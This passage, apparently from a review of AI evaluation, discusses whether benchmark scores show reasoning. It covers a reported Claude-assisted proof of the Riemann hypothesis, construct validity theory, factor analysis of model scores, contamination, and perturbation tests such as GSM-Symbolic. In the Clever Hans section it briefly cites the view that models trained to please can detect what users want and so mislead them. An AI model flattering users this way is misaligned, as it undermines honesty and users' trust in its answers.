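The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 90 to 60, or 1.5, for the public test and 90 to 1 for the new one. People who disagree about whether a score "shows reasoning" often disagree about the second number in this ratio, which they cannot work out from the score.

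The example also quantifies the difference between people and machines. Hardly anyone could memorise a thousand answers, so a person's chance of scoring 95% on the public test without reasoning might be 1%. That score would then raise the examiner's confidence to 99% for the person and 60% for the model. If the model had missed that score, the examiner's confidence would have dropped from 50% to 20%, a bigger change than success produced. Critics can therefore be right to take failures more seriously than successes, as long as they give successes some weight.

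If five public tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the examiner's confidence from 50% to 88%. But if the answers to all five were in the same training data, the model could pass them all for the same reason, and the last four would add little to the first. Chen and colleagues' case is stronger because it draws on many kinds of performance, but only to the extent that no single shortcut would explain them all.

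### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

If no answer key to a test exists, a system should be very unlikely to pass it by recall. In November 2026, work on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, produced a result of this kind. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. There are infinitely many of these zeros, so checking examples could never prove the hypothesis.

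On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The checkers also confirmed that the files prove the original hypothesis, not an easier one, and rely on no extra assumptions (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

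The result rules out recall of a finished answer about as firmly as any evidence could. No published proof existed. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, but even a copy of it would not have supplied 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude had already failed to prove the hypothesis that summer, when a member of staff asked it to try, though an unreleased version improved a known result about how many of the zeros lie on the line. A model with a stored proof would probably have produced it then.

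Luck is no more plausible, because there are far too many possible texts of that length to find a valid proof by guessing. Something in the process must have favoured promising steps over the rest.

The files do not show what that process was. A finished proof records why the conclusion follows, but people often leave out the analogies and false starts that led them to the theorem. A system that can run Lean can also try many steps and keep the ones that pass, so a flawless proof may follow any number of mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had used a similar point to play down earlier AI proofs on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said those proofs mainly showed an ability to search existing techniques and recombine them quickly. But Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search, so by their definition this searching and recombining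 is reasoning.

It is harder to say how much of the work was Claude's. As with the chess player Jones's moves, credit for the proof depends on where its steps came from, and Alpöge and Claude worked on it together. Techno-Science reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing the directions and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a note in which he says that he had them combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting, and that "I guided us to the right situation". After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

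Other details suggest that Claude's share was large. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He also admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and he could hardly have supplied those parts on his own. This evidence comes from one participant, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

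Comparing the summer's failure with November's success does not isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the model may have changed in between and the field had also changed. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, an important step towards the full one. To measure the human share, researchers would have to give the same model the same problem repeatedly, with and without an expert to guide it.

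For the pair, reasoning is therefore by far the best explanation of the proof, and for Claude alone it is still a better one than recall or luck. One proof is still only one item, however hard. Williams points out that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, so AI systems have succeeded on more than one mathematical problem. But Williams also thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proof would meet Chen and colleagues' demand for a revolutionary breakthrough without supporting their claim of general intelligence, which depends on breadth.

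## Whether a test score measures the ability it is named after

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would be valuable whatever ability produced it, a model's answer to an arithmetic word problem matters only as evidence of what else the model can do. Psychologists faced the problem of inferring ability from test answers long before AI researchers did. They call an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or anxiety, a *construct*, and they have argued for a century about what it takes for a test to measure one.

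### From Boring to Cronbach and Meehl

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point for research. The everyday word covers much more, and he wanted psychologists to keep to the narrow definition until observation justified extending it.

The observations Boring had in mind were correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that show how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. People who did well on one intelligence test usually did well on another. Scores on the separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic and word relations, were less closely correlated. Boring explained that each part draws on a special ability and also on a "common factor", which is intelligence. Adding up the parts roughly cancels out the special abilities and leaves the common factor. Because the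 special abilities also matter, he did not find it odd that some competent army surgeons had scored badly.

An AI researcher could likewise define mathematical reasoning as whatever GSM8K tests. Every model with a high score would then count as reasoning mathematically, but the claim that it does would only restate its score. That claim would give a buyer no reason to expect good answers to questions outside GSM8K.

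In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) accepted that many tests need no theory behind them. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, but can still use a block test if its scores predict job performance. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the 500 words on a list can test them on a random sample of those words. Construct validity becomes an issue when neither an outcome nor a list of contents fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure, as with reasoning.

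The main example in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect that pattern if X measured anxiety rather than ambition.

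A construct gets its meaning from its relations to things people can observe and to other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of relations a nomological network. Temperature shows how such a network can grow. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly matched those judgments and gave steadier results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands when heated. People now trust a thermometer over their hand when the two readings differ, although touch was once the standard for judging thermometers.

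Cronbach and Meehl argued that a test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. This applies directly to AI. Guanghan Ning, for example, suspected that training on similar games had raised Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score more than its general ability.

They also warned that people who define a construct differently will not accept the same evidence. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, a study may convince the second, but not the first, that a test measures aggressiveness. People who define reasoning by its outcome and people who define it by its process disagree about benchmark scores in the same way.

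### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have since developed two alternatives to Cronbach and Meehl's account. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares all three as standards for testing language models.

On the network account, the makers of a reasoning benchmark should first write down how reasoning relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three layers. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, form the bottom layer. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), form the middle layer, and a general factor forms the top. The makers then build tests for each task, check that independent tests of the same task agree,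 and combine the results into a reasoning score. Across many models, that score should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to scores for an ability such as emotional intelligence.

If the predicted pattern does not appear, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and the data do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are still new to validating tests. None of this requires knowing the mechanism inside a model.

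Samuel Messick set out the argument account in 1989, and Michael Kane refined it. On their view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than to the test itself. Anyone proposing an interpretation or use has to support it, and that includes justifying its consequences. Reading a GSM8K score as a forecast of marks on next year's school problems requires a much shorter argument than reading it as evidence that a model can check an engineer's calculations. The argument requires knowledge of the model's mechanism only if the interpretation is about that mechanism, as the claim that a model reasons is when reasoning is defined as a kind of process.

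The strictest account of validity is causal. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A reasoning benchmark would then be valid only if models have a reasoning ability and those with more of it score higher because of it. If the models with high scores had memorised the answer key, the benchmark would not be measuring reasoning, however well its scores agreed with those of other tests.

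This makes validity depend on the mechanism, but a test can be valid before anyone knows that it is. Mercury thermometers measured temperature before physicists could explain them. Causal evidence can also come from outside a system, as when a perturbation test shows whether a score changes as it should if reasoning produced it.

Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because he finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. Interpretability research might supply an answer, but he thinks it has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. He also thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' abilities until there is an answer, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. He objects to the argument account because it gives evaluators little help in saying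 what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

The choice makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour, but is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out whether the process was reasoning. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", which has force here. If the same training data contained the answers to several reasoning and working-memory tests, models that remembered more of them would do better on both kinds of test, and the two scores would rise together as the theory predicts. Freiesleben replies that if a real ability causes the scores, the right correlations will follow, so checking for them is at least a necessary step.

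Cronbach and Meehl's own version included more than correlations between scores. They also recommended watching how people work through a test. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. A network for AI could similarly include predictions about the kinds of errors a model makes, or about its internal activity. These additions would bring it much closer to what the causal account requires.

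### What the makers of 445 benchmarks did

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far AI researchers follow these standards. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then discarded papers that seemed not to fit, which left 522. From these, 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

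For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed. A random sample of 46 papers went through this review twice. Agreement between the two reviews was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

Reasoning was the target of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts for which researchers have conflicting definitions or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

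In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available material, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Only 17.1% included any items chosen at random from a defined range, although Shieber's argument from a small test to a vast range of inputs depends on random selection. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that many AI researchers use as a test. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those problems is a poor guide to how it would do on the same problems with awkward numbers.

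Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models. If one model gets 80 out of 100 items right and another gets 84, the difference could easily be luck, but a table that ranks the second model higher doesn't show this.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure and say what they are leaving out. They should stop other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose representative items, explain the drawbacks of any material they reuse, and keep some items secret to check for contamination. After testing, they should report how uncertain the scores are and study the errors. Finally, they should explain openly why they think the benchmark measures the ability.

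Bean and colleagues apply this to GSM8K and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They wish its makers had withheld some problems, because models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They also want more clarity when someone treats a score on "math problems" as a score for "logical reasoning". In the terms used earlier, they largely accept the generalisation claim within school mathematics but find the reasoning claim underargued.

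The review covers papers from academic conferences up to 2024, so its percentages do not cover later tests such as Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI-3, or the private tests that companies run. A benchmark could also follow all eight of its recommendations for good practice and still reward a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

### From olympiad problems to reasoning

A benchmark that fails to support a grand claim may still support a modest one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, therefore ask evaluators to begin with the claim and work out what evidence it needs. They separate claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, from claims about a construct. They then use five kinds of validity:

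- *Content validity*: the items cover everything relevant to the claim.
- *Criterion validity*: the scores agree with an accepted outside measure, or predict it.
- *Construct validity*: the scores reflect the construct and nothing else. The parts of the test should relate to one another as theory predicts (structural validity). Scores should agree with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity), and should not track constructs that are supposed to be separate (discriminant validity).
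- *External validity*: the result holds in other settings.
- *Consequential validity*: acting on the scores has the effects people intend.

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. People might conclude any of the following.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It solves about 75% of olympiad problems like these | Correct marking, and more problems, since 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89% |
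| It will solve future olympiad problems | Problems from every branch of the contest, written after the model's training and worded in different ways |
| It will answer questions from a linear algebra textbook | Scores on the textbook questions, or proof that olympiad scores predict them in other models |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Agreement with different tests of mathematical reasoning, little dependence on memory or fluent writing, and the expected relations between subskills |
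| It reasons as well as a human expert | The same evidence for common sense, for adapting to new situations and for noticing its own mistakes |

The claim about linear algebra does not require a theory of reasoning. If models' olympiad scores reliably predict their textbook scores, a buyer can rely on the prediction even if nobody agrees on what the olympiad measures. Salaudeen and colleagues find this inference plausible because they think olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. But the contest is designed for people who have not been to university, so giving the model some textbook questions would be safer.

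The claim that a test measures mathematical reasoning can't be checked against a textbook, because no set of questions constitutes reasoning. The evidence has to come from a pattern of results. A model that reasons well should also do well on unfamiliar logic puzzles, and about as well on this year's olympiad as on older ones whose solutions are widely available online. A model that relied on remembered solutions would do much worse on the new problems. Someone who defines reasoning strictly by the process used would want more evidence, since a model could pass both checks by trying thousands of standard techniques until one worked.

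Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same scheme to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers tried to separate reasoning from looking things up by giving the questions to people from outside the field who could search the web. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the time limit may have made the questions harder in ways unrelated to reasoning. This check also does less to rule out recall in a model, which may have absorbed the relevant research papers in training. Salaudeen and colleagues found no comparison in the GPQA paper between its scores and those on other tests of reasoning, and they conclude that GPQA supports claims about answering questions of this type much better than claims about general reasoning.

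The last claim in the table needs evidence from outside mathematics, which not even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can supply.

Salaudeen and colleagues admit that claims about constructs need a nomological network and that nobody has yet worked one out for AI. An evaluator can therefore use their scheme to identify what is missing from an argument about reasoning, but the scheme does not supply it.

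### Whether one ability lies behind all the scores

Public leaderboards hold thousands of results from many models, and they show that a model that scores higher than others on one benchmark usually does so on most other benchmarks. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Many psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, which plays the same role as Boring's common factor.

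The usual method for finding such a factor is factor analysis. In the simplest case, a model's score on test *i* is

x_i = λ_i f + e_i,

where f is the model's level on the common factor, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly test i depends on that factor, and e_i is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are on a standard scale and the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is λ_i × λ_j. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 would therefore correlate at 0.64, and the factor would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the differences between models on each test. A researcher starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings.

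An early study of only 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Later studies with more models found a single dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one across 591 models and 12 tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks.

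These results give some support to pooled scales like Epoch AI's, because it is reasonable to combine tests into one number when their scores rise together. They also make it harder to claim that each benchmark measures a separate ability. As Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, if scores on a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with scores on history trivia as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, nobody could tell from the scores that the benchmark measured mathematical ability in particular.

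Factor analysis also doesn't show what the common factor is. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Kearns suspected that the size of language models (their number of parameters) played a similar role to age. To check, he took the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up details in a list of objects, and the lowest was 0.11, between a task about sport and one about who is lying.

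Kearns then calculated the expected score on each task for a model of each size, and measured how far each model scored above or below it. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48. Size therefore explained part of the tendency of scores to rise together, but much of that tendency remained after accounting for it.

Kearns then built size into the factor model, so that an AI model's level on each ability depends on the logarithm of its size plus a remainder specific to that model. This version fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The dominant factor disappeared, which suggests that it had largely reflected size. The abilities he estimated this way also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a rival method from computer science did.

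The common factor may still reflect ability. Older children do know more words, and larger models may reason better because they are larger. But larger models also store more facts, so a factor that rises with size could reflect better reasoning, better memory or both. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is equally hard to interpret, because models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training data and in how many test items that data contained. Any of these differences could raise many scores at once. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason, but Kearns kept nearly all of his, so his sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

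Kearns gives several reasons why methods designed for people may mislead researchers who apply them to models. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, so the models on a leaderboard may not be a representative sample. The population of models also changes much faster than a human population, and a factor that appears one year may be gone the next. And people have no counterpart to parameter count, which designers choose and which affects almost every score.

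Ilić and Gignac's study gives more direct evidence. They expected to find separate factors for several abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading and writing. According to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor plus a factor that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. Reasoning did not appear as a separate factor. This is a problem for Freiesleben's plan to start from the human theory, though he expects researchers may have to revise that theory for models.

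The same test can measure different things in people and in models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version when they had to remember their moves. With a record of their moves, they averaged 0.98 across all versions, so remembering was evidently their main difficulty. The models always had the full record, and several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with a written description.

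Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information while models struggle to use information they already have. GPT-5's improvement could also mean that it had trouble reading the pictures. Either way, a low score that indicates poor memory in a person indicates something else in a model. Of the ten models in the study, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests that people did worse on. Those were the two strongest models, so later ones may resemble people more closely, but the study is too small to show a trend.

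A factor that describes differences between models need not describe anything that happens inside one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes. In the same way, a single scale of general ability could describe the differences between 4,395 models well even if none of them had a single general mechanism for solving problems. To find out what one model's score depends on, researchers have to change something and test that model again.

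## Changing the problems to tell reasoning from memory and shortcuts

In 1904 many people in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could add, read a clock and recognise the composer of a piece of music. He tapped out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the real explanation in 1907. Hans was watching the questioner's face, and he stopped tapping when he saw a slight change of expression. He failed if he could not see the face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans could read Pfungst's expression even when Pfungst tried to keep a straight face.

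Pfungst's experiments could show whether Hans was calculating or reading faces because they varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which would matter only if Hans was reading faces. Sending the trainer away ruled out secret help from the trainer but not face-reading, because any questioner who knew the answer would give the same signals. A useful control changes something that matters under one explanation but not the other, as Shepard and Metzler did when they varied the angle between two objects.

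Hans's owner believed in the horse's abilities, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The essay warns that users of language models may be just as easy to mislead, because developers train the models to please people and the models are good at detecting what a user wants. A user who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers helps the model much as Hans's questioners helped him. A benchmark prevents this kind of help because its makers write the prompts in advance. But the model can still get the answers from its training data or from clues in the problems.

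### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination happens easily because developers collect training text from all over the web. That text may include a benchmark's problems, its answer key, or a forum post that works through a solution. A developer can search the training data for exact copies, but will easily miss a translation or a paraphrase. Outsiders usually can't search the data at all, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

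The simplest check is to write new problems of the same kind and see whether the score falls. A fall could also mean that the new problems are harder. One way to estimate the difference in difficulty is to test an older model whose training ended before either set was published. Suppose the older model scores 70% on the old problems and 66% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 90% and 75%. The new problems then seem to be about 4 points harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, it leaves 11 points of the recent model's 15-point drop unexplained, and contamination is the obvious candidate.

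A model may also benefit from training on problems that merely resemble the test items. Mitchell's lecture calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. The model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers, without the more general ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. No sharp line separates this from learning a method, but the less a new problem resembles anything in the training data, the less retrieval can explain a correct answer.

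Shortcuts are a separate difficulty. A shortcut is a feature of the test items, such as the backgrounds that Greene's pigeons used, that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. New items from the same source usually share the feature, so comparing scores on old and new items does not expose the shortcut.

### One problem and seven variants

A test might include this word problem: "Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls and gives 5 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5, or 19. Two systems could get this right without working out what the problem describes. One has memorised that the answer to the problem about Lena's rolls is 19. The other always multiplies the first two numbers in a problem and subtracts the third. The table shows what each would answer if a tester changed the problem.

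| Change | The problem after the change | Correct answer | Answer from memory | Answer by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls and gives 5 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 bolts and gives 13 bolts to a friend. How many bolts does he have left? | 43 | 19, if it recognises the problem | 43 |
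| New story | A train has 3 carriages with 40 seats each, and 17 seats are empty. How many seats are taken? | 103 | None | 103 |
| New wording | Lena gave a neighbour 5 rolls. She had bought 4 bags, each with 6 rolls. How many rolls does she have left? | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Irrelevant addition | Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls. Of these, 3 rolls are slightly smaller than the rest. She gives 5 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? | 19 | 19 | 21 |
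| Relevant addition | Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls and gives 5 rolls to a neighbour, who gives 2 back. How many rolls does she have left? | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| Missing information | Lena buys 4 bags of rolls and gives 5 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? | Impossible to say | 19 | None |
| Altered rule | The original problem, with every number, including the answer, in base eight | 23 (two eights and three) | 19 | 19 |

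Changing the names and numbers exposes a system that relies on memory, but the shortcut still works, even on the problem about the train. Adding an irrelevant detail exposes a system that uses the shortcut, but one that recognises Lena and her rolls still gives the right answer. A tester who makes only one of these changes can therefore miss the real reason for a system's correct answers. Combining them, for instance by adding the smaller rolls to a problem with new numbers, exposes both systems.

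A tester can also send the unchanged problem several times to see how much a model's answers vary by chance. The tester needs to know this before attributing a wrong answer to any of the changes. Repeating the problem does not distinguish between the two systems.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the best-known experiment of this kind on school mathematics. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. Most of the 25 models they tested scored higher on the original problems than on the average new version, as one would expect if the originals were in their training data. But the new numbers hardly affected GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time.

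Irrelevant additions lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such additions lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

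The results better support the narrower conclusion that models that subtracted the five kiwis had learned to turn certain phrases into operations without checking whether the operation made sense. But school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a system that reasons might also make this mistake by assuming that the examiner meant to exclude the smaller kiwis. o1-preview's 17.5-point drop also does not show that the model had been using a shortcut on the large majority of problems it still got right.

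Later researchers have studied the changes themselves more closely. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes three kinds that preserve a question's meaning: changes in politeness and tone, surface noise such as irregular spacing, and restructuring, such as turning a question into a command. A model that handles one kind well may still make mistakes on another. The politeness of a request should not change the answer to a sum, so any consistent effect shows that the model's answer depends on something irrelevant.

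Rewording a problem can accidentally change its meaning. If someone shortens a problem to "Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls and gives away 3", a reader may take the 3 to mean rolls, leaving 21, or bags, leaving 6 rolls. A model that answers 6 has not misread the problem. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which used up to 902 problems from GSM8K, one language model wrote the alternative wordings and others checked that they were equivalent. This catches many bad rewordings, though a checking model could misread a problem in the same way as the models under test.

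Testers also need a baseline that shows how much a model's score varies when the problems stay the same. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems, but only 84 after the names are changed. If it also solves 84 when retested with the original names, the name change probably didn't cause the drop. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) allows for this by including 300 runs of its 100 original problems for each model, alongside 4,084 altered versions that should have the same answers. The alterations include long stretches of extra text and conflicting instructions. With so many versions of each problem, a researcher can also see how large a change has to be before a model starts to fail, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

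### Altered rules

Changing a rule is a more demanding control, because the system has to depart from what it has seen many times. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with a test on which GPT-3 had done as well as people or better, according to a 2023 paper. In a typical item, abc changes to abd, and the test-taker has to say what pqrs changes to. The usual answer is pqrt, because t follows s in the alphabet. Mitchell and Lewis supplied an alphabet with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. If u came straight after s, for example, the answer would be pqru.

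People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Mitchell and Lewis found a similar pattern in most cases when they altered two other analogy tests, one using grids of digits and the other short stories. The models' original scores had evidently depended partly on familiar material. The models may still have understood "the next one along", because trouble keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list would also lower their scores. They were also early models, so the result may not apply to those on sale in late 2026.

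A more recent check had a very different result. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models behave in everyday encounters between robots and people, and one version gives the model specific social norms to follow. A model might pass because it already knows how people usually behave, so the researchers reversed the norms. To give an invented example, a robot that had to knock before entering a room might now have to enter without knocking. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed an episode under the original norms, it also passed with the norms reversed.

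That is good evidence that the models were following the norms they received. Some passes are lucky, so we should expect a few successes to fail a retest even if nothing has changed, and here only one did. But following a reversed instruction may be much easier than solving a chain of problems under an unfamiliar rule, so the result does not show how current models would handle altered rules in general.

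Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts differently, by asking for the rule behind each answer in ConceptARC, its set of simple grid puzzles. Among correct answers, the models' rules matched the intended one less often than people's did. The input format helps to explain the difference, since people saw coloured squares while the models received arrays of digits, with 8 standing for light blue, for example. OpenAI's o3 had earlier scored 87.5% on a set of 100 harder puzzles in the same digit format.

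In one ConceptARC puzzle, nearly all the people described the rule in terms of horizontal and vertical, and so did Anthropic's Claude. Google's Gemini instead stated a rule about the numerical values of the colour codes. That rule fitted all the examples, but Gemini's grid was wrong. Many of the models' other unintended rules referred to details such as individual colours or digits instead of the concept. Mitchell therefore thinks accuracy alone may overestimate how well these models reason abstractly.

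A tester could check this by shuffling the codes, so that light blue became 3 instead of 8. The shuffle would not affect a system that had noticed which shapes were horizontal, but it would mislead one that relied on which number was larger. Testers can therefore ask a model for its rule to get an idea of what it might be relying on, then change the puzzle to see whether its answers depend on it.

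A model's accuracy can depend on how familiar the answer is, as well as how familiar the problem is. "Embers of autoregression", a paper Mitchell describes, compared tasks that were equivalent except in how common their correct outputs were in ordinary text. GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was unusual text. A system that only followed the steps of the task would do equally well however common the output was. The errors suggest that GPT-4 combined those steps with a prediction of likely text, so a single answer may draw on both reasoning and memory.

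### Consistency and Humanity's First Exam

Most published scores are based on one attempt at each item, which makes it hard to tell what a model can do reliably from what it sometimes gets right. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta that AI agents' performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when they have to succeed on eight runs.

If the agent had a 60% chance of success at every task on every run, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.6^8, or 1.7%, of the tasks. It actually did so on 25%, so it must have been highly reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A tester can then look for what the reliable tasks have in common. They might all be short, or all closely resemble published examples.

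*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models using both repeated attempts and changed problems. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family is built from one easy question that people would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and got every family right at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

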